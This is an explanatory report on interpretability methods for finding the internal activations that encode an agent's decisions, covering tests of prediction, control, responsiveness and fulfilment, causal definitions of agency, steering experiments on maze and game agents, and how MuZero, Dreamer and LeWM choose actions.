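# Identifying which internal representations of a learned world model encode an agent's decisions

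## World models, plans and decisions inside a neural network

In machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a game-playing program, a warehouse robot, and a language model that browses websites and fills in forms. Most such agents now run on neural networks. During training, an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers in the network until it behaves well, but nobody labels what those numbers represent. When a trained agent plans, some of its internal activity concerns the world, some concerns the effects its actions would have, and some concerns what it is going to do. Interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, has methods for telling these apart, though they are not fully settled.

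### A robot, a corridor and a door on a timer

An example is a robot in a corridor of seven squares, with a charger on square 7. A sliding door between squares 6 and 7 runs on a timer that repeatedly shuts it for six ticks and then opens it for four. At each tick the robot moves forward, moves back or waits. It earns 10 points for reaching the charger, loses 1 point every tick, and loses 2 more for bumping into the shut door. Its camera shows which square it is on and whether the door is open, but not the timer.

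A neural network turns the camera image into an action in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights that stay fixed after training, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums (such as replacing every negative number with zero), and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and they change with every image.

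The mapping from the agent's situation to its actions, taken as a whole, is its policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g),$$

which means that the action at time $t$ comes from a set of probabilities that depend on the task $g$ and on the history $h_t$ of everything the agent has observed and done so far. The history matters in the corridor because a shut door looks the same with five ticks to go as with one. To time its approach well, the network has to keep some kind of count.

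The network summarises the situation, including the count, in a vector of numbers called its latent state, $z_t = \phi(h_t)$. Zhu warns against confusing this with the true state of the environment, $s_t$, since the two need not match one to one. The network might store the count in a single activation, spread it across a hundred, or store only an approximate value such as "soon". The same vector may also encode things that aren't part of the corridor, such as what the robot will do next.

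### World models, built in or grown

A world model is the part of a system that represents the state of its environment and how that state changes, including under the agent's actions. Zhu writes the part that models change as $p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, which predicts the next latent state from the current latent state and an action. For example, a good model of the corridor predicts "square 6, two ticks left" from the state "square 5, three ticks left" and the action "forward".

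Some agents have an explicit world model, a separate module that engineers build in and train to forecast what happens next. MuZero, for example, searches through the futures its model predicts, while Dreamer uses its model's predictions to train its policy. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) write in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that there is "no mystery involved" about where an explicit model sits. Other agents are model-free. Their training rewards good actions and adjusts the policy directly, without requiring forecasts. Structures that look like models or plans can still form in these agents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, decodes plans from the memory of a model-free agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

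For a certain class of agents this is no accident, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved. Take an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent and each reachable from every other. Give the agent goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals in a row, and suppose that it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then its choices alone determine an estimate of the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

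$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Richens and colleagues estimate transition probabilities by giving an agent either-or goals and observing which branch it pursues, because a competent agent's choice shows which branch is more likely to succeed. If a transition happens half the time and the agent performs within 10% of the best possible on goals 51 sub-goals deep, the method estimates the transition's probability to within about 0.11. In a test on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, it recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agent failed completely at some goals. However, an agent that cares only about the result of its next action can perform perfectly without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

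The original theorem does not cover the corridor, because the robot cannot see the timer, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to hidden states and to agents that act partly at random. Both proofs work from the policy, meaning what the agent does when given a goal, so neither locates anything inside a network. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they show the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

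### What people mean by "world model"

The idea of a world model goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry small working models of the world and try out actions in them before acting. The term has become more contested as it has grown popular. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea's history and finds "no consensus" on what a world model is or what it should predict. Zhu calls the meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", and the survey *World Models* (2026) finds no definition that everyone accepts.

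Much of the disagreement over the term is about whether a world model has to respond to actions. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, contrasts two definitions. In NVIDIA's, a world model learns how environments behave and generates videos of them, while Danijar Hafner and his colleagues define it mainly by its ability to predict the consequences of actions. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) separates three kinds of system called world models: predictors of latent states, predictors of future frames given an action, and general video generators. *World Models* proposes reserving "predictive world models" for systems that forecast the results of actions and using "generative world simulators" for those that produce realistic video. A pure video generator could produce a lifelike clip of the robot and sliding door in the corridor but could not predict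 what would have happened if the robot had waited.

Li and colleagues deliberately leave out actions and ask only when a network models the state of the world. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner moves around a living room, and the world model is its position on a floor plan. The network contains that model if some simple function, such as a linear one, can recover the position from the activations. Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. No comparably simple function may recover the position from the raw camera input, because then the network has learned nothing, and none may recover it from the network's output, because then the task itself has forced the information to be there. The second condition is a problem for anyone looking for decisions, because the network's output is the robot's next action. Finding that action one layer earlier is hardly a discovery, though finding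 it several ticks earlier might be.

Researchers also disagree about whether choosing actions is part of a world model. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li sorts world models into renderers, which generate images, simulators, which predict how states change, and planners, which propose actions. If a planner counts as a world model, the agent's decisions lie inside its world model by definition. In the older reinforcement learning usage, the world model predicts the results of possible actions and a separate component chooses among them. This usage is more useful for finding the representations that encode decisions.

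The boundary may not hold in trained networks. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts world models as mirrors of nature with world models as maps for action, which keep only the "differences that make a difference" for the system's goals. A robot with a map for action might store something like "time to set off" instead of the number of ticks left, combining a fact about the door with an intention.

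### Five things the robot's network may hold

When the robot is on square 4 with three ticks left on the timer, its next three actions come too early to get through the door. The state of the world is square 4, door shut, three ticks left. The predicted effect of an action is the state one tick later. Forward leads to square 5, wait to square 4 and back to square 3, each with two ticks left. The value of an action is the number of points the robot can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Forward and wait are each worth 6, and back is worth 5. The plan might be "forward, forward, wait, forward", in which case the action the robot is about to take is "forward".

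Forward and wait tie because the trip takes four ticks whether the robot pauses now or at the door. A second robot in the same spot, with the same forecasts and values, could instead follow the plan "wait, forward, forward, forward", so the values do not determine the plan. The next action does not determine it either, because "forward, wait, forward, forward" is just as quick and starts with the same step as the first robot's plan. A network may also lack some of the five, since training can produce a policy that goes almost directly from the state to the action, with no values or plan in between.

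Ties like this pull the five apart. On square 6, next to the door, they move in lockstep:

| What the network may hold | Door has just opened | Door opens in one tick |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Square 6, door open | Square 6, door shut, one tick left |
| Predicted effect of "forward" | Robot on square 7 | Robot still on square 6, after a bump |
| Value of forward, wait, back | 9, 8, 7 | 6, 8, 7 |
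| Plan | Forward | Wait, forward |
| Next action | Forward | Wait |

Any activation that differs between the two columns predicts the next action perfectly, even one that only registers the bright gap of the open doorway. The decision is hard to find because a competent agent acts on the state of the world, sometimes by computing effects and values first, so every representation from the state to the action correlates with what the agent does.

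Neuroscientists have argued about a version of this problem for years. Many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent the values of actions. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated a learner that chooses between two options and adjusts only its probability of choosing each, without computing the value of either. They then simulated neurons whose firing followed that probability. The standard analysis classified 38% of these neurons as representing the value of an action, where chance would give 9.5%. The probability of choosing an option tracks the difference between the two values, so it correlates with both, and in noisy data often only one of the two correlations reaches significance. Adding the actual choice to the analysis as a control reduced the figure only to 36%.

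They proposed testing whether neurons follow the sum of the two values, which is uncorrelated with the difference when both values vary equally. A later analysis of rat recordings, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, used this kind of test to separate value from policy. It found that between 26% and 63% of value-responsive neurons, depending on the brain area, followed the sum. This counts against the view that these signals encode only policy.

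Artificial agents raise the same difficulty. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained a second network to predict an agent's next five moves in Sokoban, with and without access to the agent's activations. Access moderately improved the predictions for two agents without a built-in world model. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may hold plans, or may hold the state of the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw picture, but they do not decide between these explanations.

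### Reading activations, changing them, and why anyone wants to

One of the two main tools researchers use is the probe, a small classifier or regression, usually linear, that they train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. If a probe can recover the number of ticks left on the timer, the activations carry that information, but the layers that produce the action may not use it.

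Researchers test whether a representation affects a network's output by changing the activations while the network is running. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to continue product reviews one character at a time, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative reviews when the neuron's discoverers fixed its value at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.

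Researchers look for these representations so that they can predict, diagnose and control what an agent does. Chung and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that might run a red light to save time, where a warning even a few seconds ahead would let someone intervene. In their Sokoban tests, all five predicted moves were correct in 87% of cases with access to MuZero's plans, compared with 40% without it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, before a language model had written any of its reasoning, linear probes could tell whether it was going to call an external tool, with over 90% accuracy in all four combinations of model and benchmark.

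An agent's outputs alone cannot show why it failed, as *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) argues. Suppose the robot bumps into the shut door. It may have miscounted the ticks, been wrong about what moving forward does to a shut door, penalized bumps too little, or made a sound plan that a later layer corrupted. All four faults can produce the same behavior, but each needs a different repair.

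Confusing the five does the most damage when an engineer tries to control the robot. To keep it back from the door, the engineer could overwrite its count of the timer. The robot would probably stay back, but because its model of the door would now be wrong, and anything else that relied on the count would go wrong too. Overwriting the plan would keep the robot where it is and leave its model of the corridor intact.

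## Stating what would count as a decision variable

The engineer who wants to overwrite the robot's plan without changing its count of the ticks has to know beforehand what would distinguish the plan from the count. A single layer of a modest network can hold tens of thousands of activations, many of them correlated with the next action. It is safer to fix the criterion before looking, because anyone who first picks out a promising activation and then works out why it should be called a decision will usually find a reason.

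The target is a decision variable, an internal variable that encodes the agent's choice. It should pass four tests: prediction, control, responsiveness and fulfilment.

The prediction test is the easiest to pass. A variable passes if knowing its value improves a forecast of the agent's action. An activation that tracks the flicker of a ceiling lamp fails because the flicker doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

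A variable controls the action if setting it to another value changes the action to match. Suppose the robot's network keeps a copy of each choice to forecast its next camera image. The copy predicts the action perfectly but does not control it, because if the engineer overwrites the copy, the robot moves exactly as before and only the forecast goes wrong.

A variable is responsive if it changes when the consequences of the action change. Suppose the camera also shows the charger, and the engineer moves the charger from square 7 to square 1. The robot's plan should reverse. Its tick count fails this test because it stays the same, even though it predicts the action in the original corridor and overwriting it changes what the robot does. A reflex also fails, because an activation that fires at the bright gap of the open doorway and drives the robot forward will keep firing if the square beyond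 the door becomes a pit.

Fulfilment means that the action brings about what the variable stands for. If the engineer sets the plan to "back", the robot ends up one square back. If the engineer sets the robot's record of the charger's location to square 3, the robot drives to square 3 and finds nothing there, because the record was a belief and the edit made it false. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, since a belief is supposed to match the world, while an intention is supposed to make the world match it. Action values fail in the same way as beliefs. On square 6, with the door one tick from opening, "forward" is worth 6 points. If the engineer raises the stored value to 9, the robot bumps into the door and still gets only 6.

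| Candidate | Prediction | Control | Responsiveness | Fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker of the ceiling lamp | No | No | No | No |
| Spare copy of the choice | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ticks left on the timer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Location of the charger | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Value of "forward" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The mouse on the ice

Responsiveness is the hardest of the four to state exactly, because it concerns what the agent would have done in a different world. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes it by defining agents, roughly, as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a valve would, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change its size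 if the pipe were wider.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. This choice is the variable $D$. The floor is icy, so the mouse's position $X$ matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. These are the ordinary, or object-level, variables, and their causal graph is the chain $D \to X \to U$.

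Nothing in that chain marks $D$ as a choice, since the same chain could describe a coin that tips a lever that rings a bell. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. Here $\tilde X$ is the slipperiness $p$, $\tilde U$ is the cheese probability $q$, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule. A mechanised causal graph contains both kinds of variable, with arrows between the mechanism variables wherever one influences another.

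An experimenter can intervene at either level. Pushing the mouse to the left once changes $X$ but no mechanism. Making the ice permanently slipperier, and letting the mouse find out over repeated trials, changes $\tilde X$, and the mouse can adapt. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) draws the same distinction between interventions that agents can't see and interventions that they can see before choosing a policy, and it extends the theory to combinations of the two.

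Going right gets the cheese with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, since the mouse succeeds if neither the ice nor the cheese surprises it, or if both do. The advantage of right over left comes to

$$(2p-1)(2q-1),$$

which is positive when $p$ and $q$ lie on the same side of one half.

| $p$ (goes where it chose) | $q$ (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese, right | Chance of cheese, left | Best choice |
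|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.14 | Right |

Moving the cheese or reversing the ice changes the best rule, so the graph has arrows from $\tilde U$ and $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$.

With the same numbers, an experimenter might be able to distinguish a choice from the beliefs behind it by reversing both the ice and the cheese. The choice then returns to "right", while the beliefs about the ice and the cheese both stay reversed. Action values also return to their original levels, but they change separately from the choice in the last row, where better grip raises the value of "right" from 0.70 to 0.86 and the mouse still goes right.

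### Reading decisions off the graph

The experimenter draws the arrows by brute force, testing whether one variable influences another by varying the first, holding everything else fixed, and observing the second. Kenton and colleagues label some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is terminal if it meets two conditions: $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ when the experimenter cuts $W$ off from everything $W$ affects, and $\tilde V$ stops responding when the experimenter cuts $V$ off from everything $V$ affects.

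In the mouse's world, $U$ has no effects to cut, so the mouse keeps adapting to where the cheese is. It would have no reason to adapt if its choice no longer influenced its position. The arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ is therefore terminal. The arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ is not terminal, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its chance of getting cheese did not depend on its position.

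A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and a utility if one points out of it. All other variables are chance variables. In the mouse example, this makes $D$ a decision, $U$ a utility and $X$ something the mouse cares about only as a means to an end.

The rule also separates a choice from the movement that follows it. In another of their examples, a human can override an agent's actions, so the graph includes both the action the agent chose and the action that took place. The agent's rule for choosing adapts to how the human overrides its actions, so the procedure identifies the chosen action as the decision. In a network, the last value computed before the motors may therefore not be the decision variable.

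Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph of decisions and utilities under five assumptions:

- Every agent acts optimally in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
- An agent that faces a tie always breaks it the same way.
- Only the mechanisms of decisions receive terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes.
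- Each connected cluster of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.

When the last condition fails, the procedure can misidentify agents and decisions. If a human and a robot share the same utility, the procedure merges them into one agent. If an agent can affect its own utility only through another agent's reaction, the procedure treats the first agent's decision as a chance variable.

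The assumptions about optimality and ties are more of a problem for trained networks. Networks are rarely optimal, especially in situations that differ from their training. Ties can also occur. The robot on square 4, for example, earns the same whether it pauses now or at the door. Random starting weights alone could therefore lead two training runs to different plans, and an experimenter who had also changed something else between the runs would mistake the difference for a response to that change.

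A weaker guarantee requires fewer assumptions. The procedure finds a decision if the model includes something the agent influences and cares about enough to adapt to, and if the experimenter can make changes that shift the best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these assumptions alone, it may also mislabel other variables as decisions, so a researcher can expect a list of candidates that includes some false positives.

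### The result depends on the variables one starts with

The most persistent objection to this account is that its answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using the example of a thermometer built in a factory. The blueprint determines how the thermometer is built, and how it is built determines whether its readings are correct. If the modeller includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer is the decision. If correctness is left out instead, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is its utility.

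They accept the point. A choice of variables is a frame, and whether something is a decision or a utility only makes sense within one. They argue that each of the three labellings is reasonable for the question its modeller had in mind, and they advise modellers to include the things they are concerned about, to be clear about how to measure and set each variable, and to avoid variables that overlap in meaning. In the discussion under zac_kenton's post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, he adds that he expects the presence of an agent to survive a coarser choice of variables, though he has no results to show it. He says that the number of agents and the variables that count as decisions do not survive. His expectation therefore helps little here, because the search is trying to establish which variable is the decision.

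Ryan Carey objected in the same discussion that a physical system is not already divided into ordinary variables and mechanisms. Someone has to decide what counts as a policy, and he doubted that there was a right answer for a spinal reflex or for an ant that fights for its queen. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that the division comes from repetition. In a game played many times, the policy in one round depends on what happened in earlier rounds. If one drops the earlier rounds from the graph and merges the repeated mechanisms, a direct arrow from the payoffs to the policy remains. He conceded that a reflex gets its agency from evolution, as a thermostat gets it from its designers, and he suggested setting apart "proper agents", which can adapt without further evolution, design or training.

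*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the narrower objection that the procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only when the graph includes the mechanism variables, although the graphs with and without them describe essentially the same situation. The paper avoids this problem by using ordinary causal graphs and measuring goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise the objection. They argue that each of the four usual marks of agency depends on a prior choice. These marks are having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting. In one of their examples, the agent's boundary can be drawn around a whole network or around only its last few layers, which makes the earlier layers part of the environment. In another, a policy that always gives the same output for the same input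 is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the policy is regarded as a single fixed function. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) replies that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system, and proposes to ground agency in how the system processes information.

A search for decision variables can proceed without settling that dispute. If two researchers agree on the boundary, the list of candidates and the allowed interventions, there is a fact about whether a given activation qualifies. The objection does rule out calling an activation "the decision" without naming the other candidates it was compared with.

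### Two meanings of "would have adapted"

In a trained network, the ordinary variables are activations, and an activation's mechanism is the set of weights that computes it from the previous layer. These weights no longer change, which is a problem for the whole account, since it counted the mouse as an agent on the grounds that its decision rule could change.

By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, in most reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

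"Would have adapted" can then mean one of two things. On the retraining reading, the experimenter changes the consequences of the actions, retrains the network and checks whether the variable differs. On the within-episode reading, the weights stay fixed, the network receives evidence of the change through its inputs or memory, and the experimenter checks whether the variable responds.

A robot's plan can respond to a change within an episode but not to retraining, or the reverse. Suppose two robots have cameras that show the charger. One trained only in corridors with the charger on square 7 and learned to go forward whatever it sees. The other trained with the charger at either end and learned to go to it. If we move the charger to square 1 and keep the weights frozen, the first robot still drives forward and the second turns back, so only the second robot's plan responds within the episode.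 If we then retrain both in corridors with the charger always on square 1, the first robot learns a new rule, but the second keeps its rule because it already works. The theorem avoids this result by allowing every possible change, including one that takes away points for touching the charger, which would alter the second robot's rule too. An experimenter who tries only a few changes could still see no response to retraining in the second robot.

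Retraining is also too loose a standard. Training shapes nearly everything in a network, including activations that respond to edges in the image, and much of this would differ if the reward had been different. The formal account can even classify an action value as a decision. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design in which one module, the critic, estimates the value of each action and another, the actor, picks the action with the highest estimate. Their procedure identifies both modules as agents and treats the critic's estimates as its decisions, made in order to match the actual reward. That describes the training process fairly, but it blurs the distinction between value and choice that a search of the actor's internal representations is supposed to draw.

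The within-episode reading has the opposite fault, because it can reject a variable that does encode a plan. A network without memory cannot discover that someone has swapped the wires for forward and back, so its plan will not respond to the swap. A failed test therefore counts against a variable only if the network could have noticed the change. With that condition, the within-episode reading suits the purpose of this report better, because it concerns the existing network rather than one that training might have produced.

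It also takes far less computation than the full procedure. Kenton estimates that the number of steps in the full procedure grows with the square of the number of variables, and a layer of 32,768 activations has over a billion ordered pairs. If each mechanism intervention required a new training run, nobody could carry out the procedure. Everitt says that the work is valuable mainly because it clarifies concepts, and that whether a practical algorithm exists is almost irrelevant.

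### A mouse that follows edited cheese

A maze-solving network from 2023 shows how easily a variable can be mistaken for a decision. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to guide a mouse to cheese that always lay within the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Turner, Mini and colleagues looked for the internal source of this behaviour in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues reported fuller measurements in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

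The network has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers, which pass a small filter over the image, preserving the layout of the maze. It takes the whole maze as input at once and has no memory. About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. The team inspected these channels and found 11 whose positive values were at the cheese's location and moved when the cheese moved.

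They then ran the network on one maze with those 11 channels set to their values from another maze. The most likely action at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the action mostly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

In one experiment, the team set a single activation in channel 55 to a large positive value (+5.5) at a chosen spot. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to each step along the route to a target square, so that long routes wouldn't score lower just for being long. In 13 × 13 mazes, this measure averaged 0.647 over all squares when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when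 they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese outside these channels. The edits worked well near the route to the top-right corner and poorly far from it. Turner's rough guess was a success rate of 50% for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right.

Turner and colleagues called the channels part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader asked why they did not call the channels the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief should change when the cheese moves. Turner replied that he considered changing this belief to be one way of retargeting the motivation, and that any motivation must ultimately consist of parts that are not themselves motivations. According to another reply, different cheese channels seem to start slightly different computations,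 each of which encourages going to the cheese under its own conditions.

The four tests favour the reader. Cheese location helps to predict the action. Using the distance between the cheese and the top-right corner and two measures of the distance between the cheese and the fork, Mini and colleagues correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes with a fork, against 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The channels pass the control test, because editing them changes where the mouse goes. They also respond when the cheese moves, which changes the payoff of each path. They fail the fulfilment test, because an edit that stands for "cheese here" produces no cheese. Reading the edit as "go here" doesn't solve this, because the mouse often doesn't go to the marked spot, just as it sometimes doesn't go to real cheese when the network is unedited. A variable that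 has the same value whether the mouse takes the path to the cheese or the path to the corner cannot determine which one it takes. Whatever does determine this has to combine the cheese channels with the walls and the mouse's tendency to head for the corner, and Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet understand how the rest of the network uses these channels.

A related experiment supports the same conclusion. The team recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference while the mouse moved. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. Adding the difference had very little effect, which makes sense if the edit changes whether the network detects the cheese, since it already does. The subtraction also worked in other mazes, provided the cheese was in a similar place. One commenter proposed repeating it layer by layer, reasoning that the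 layer where it stops working should be where the network has begun to plan its moves.

The distinction between a goal belief and a decision matters for controlling an agent. The reader who questioned the word "motivation" argued that editing beliefs will not give reliable control over a capable agent, because nobody can foresee what a false belief will lead to in a complicated enough plan. Turner agreed. The distinction also affects how to judge an agent, since a mouse that heads for where an edit has made it believe the cheese is acts sensibly on a false belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extracts both a map of the surroundings and a plan from a language model in a navigation task, to assess the model's behaviour against its beliefs as well as the true map.

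### Agents with several goals

Later attempts to redirect toy agents gave them more than one thing to pursue. In the game Heist, an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open the locks that block its way to a gem. In one experiment, a small network with five convolutional layers was trained on this game and then placed in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. With 4.8 added to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key first 94% of the time, and with 5.8 subtracted, it went for the red key first 52% of the time.

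This looks more like setting a choice than moving imaginary cheese does, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, in normal play, strongly negative activations marked the places the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected things. Adding a constant may therefore work by making the game look further along than it is, which would again edit a belief. The second reason is the agent's preference for blue. The agent went for the blue key even when the gem lay open and there were no locks to make the key useful. Its target did not respond to the changed consequences within the episode, although an agent trained without locks would presumably have learned to go straight to the gem.

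The two readings differed more in an experiment with Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Probes that predicted the agent's next goal from its activations, such as the next item it would gather or make, did no better than probes that read the game state directly, and pushing the activations in the directions the probes had found did not change the agent's goals. The experimenter then trained the agent further with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and copied only the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights was enough to make it pursue the new goal as well as the fully retrained version did. In the terms of Kenton and colleagues, the new reward was an intervention on the mechanism of the utility, and the copied weights were the decision rule's response to it. On the retraining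 reading, the agent's behaviour was aimed at reward, but the probes found no separate, editable record of a goal in its activations.

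## Tracing where actions enter and leave an agent with an explicit world model

In an agent with an explicit world model, engineers choose which components take an action as input and which produce one as output. Researchers can therefore use the agent's equations to identify where its decision could be encoded before they record any activations. They can also tell which activations will contain an action only because another component supplied it.

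MuZero, Dreamer, TD-MPC2 and LeWM select actions in different parts of the agent, and only some of them use predictions when acting. In the equations below, $o_t$ is an observation, $a_t$ an action and $z$ a latent state, and a hat marks a prediction.

### MuZero

MuZero plays board games and Atari video games. As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, it consists of three networks and a search procedure. The networks compute

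$$z^0 = \text{represent}(o_1,\dots,o_t), \quad (r^k, z^k) = \text{dynamics}(z^{k-1}, a^k), \quad (p^k, v^k) = \text{predict}(z^k).$$

The representation network turns past observations into a latent state. The dynamics network takes a latent state and a hypothetical action, and returns the expected reward and the next latent state. The index $k$ counts imagined steps. The prediction network returns a value $v$ and a policy prior $p$, which gives a probability for each action. An action is an input to the dynamics network and an output of the prediction network.

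The policy prior is not MuZero's decision, however. To choose an action, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores imagined futures in a series of simulations, 50 per choice in Atari and 800 in board games. Each simulation starts from the present latent state, follows a path of hypothetical actions, adds one new imagined state and updates the averages along the path. At every branching point it takes the action with the highest score

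$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average return the search has found for the action, $P(a)$ is the policy prior, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action, $N$ is the total for all actions at that point, and $c$ is about 1.25.

When the simulations end, MuZero picks a real action with probability proportional to $N(a)^{1/T}$, where $N(a)$ is the number of times the search tried action $a$ and $T$ is the temperature. If the search tried "forward" 35 times and "wait" 15 times, the agent goes forward with probability 70% at $T=1$ and 97% at $T=0.25$, the value used for the last quarter of training in Atari.

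The decision variable is therefore the tally of first moves. The search program keeps this tally outside all three networks, so researchers can read it without a probe. Because training pushes the policy prior to match these tallies, the prior predicts what the search will choose. It will correlate closely with the decision, and it also influences the decision through the score.

### Dreamer

Dreamer has no search. Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, set out the equations of its third version, DreamerV3. Its latent state has two parts, a recurrent state $m_t$ that acts as memory and a stochastic state $u_t$ that the network samples at random:

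$$m_t = \text{memory}(m_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad u_t \sim \text{encoder}(m_t, o_t),$$
$$\hat u_t \sim \text{predictor}(m_t), \qquad a_t \sim \text{actor}(m_t, u_t).$$

The encoder infers the stochastic state using the current observation, while the predictor estimates it without that observation. To imagine a future, the agent uses the predictor's estimate in place of the encoder's output, selects an action with the actor, and feeds that action back into the memory. Dreamer trains its actor entirely on such imagined trajectories.

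Dreamer does not simulate future states when it acts. It updates its memory, encodes the new image and produces an action with the actor, so the choice arises somewhere between the latent state and the actor's output. The decision is harder to locate than in MuZero because no part of Dreamer is explicitly labelled as representing it.

After training, Dreamer's actor still reads the memory and the encoder's output, and only the forecasting parts go unused. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far, in Dreamer's case, when it states that agents trained in imagination no longer need their world model once training ends. Because the actor still reads the memory, the memory is a natural place to look for plans. *Reverse-engineering memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda, NeurIPS workshop, 2025) begins to analyze its sparse representations and functional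 circuits.

Benfeghoul and colleagues also built a version in which imagination does affect the action. Before each move, their program rolls out a few imagined futures, measures their uncertainty, and adjusts $m_t$ to reduce it. The actor then uses the adjusted state to choose an action. This requires no further training, so the same weights can act with or without imagined futures, depending on the program that runs them.

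### LeWM and TD-MPC2

LeWM, short for LeWorldModel, learns from recorded observations and actions without any reward. Maes and colleagues define it by an encoder and a predictor, and add a planner that works in the latent space:

$$z_t = \text{enc}(o_t), \quad \hat z_{t+1} = \text{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t), \quad a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2.$$

Here $z_g$ is the encoding of a picture of the goal, and $H$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps those whose predicted end state is closest to the goal, samples new sequences around them and repeats. The agent executes the first few actions of the best sequence and then plans again. LeWM has no policy network, so its plan exists only as the list $a^*_{1:H}$ in the planner.

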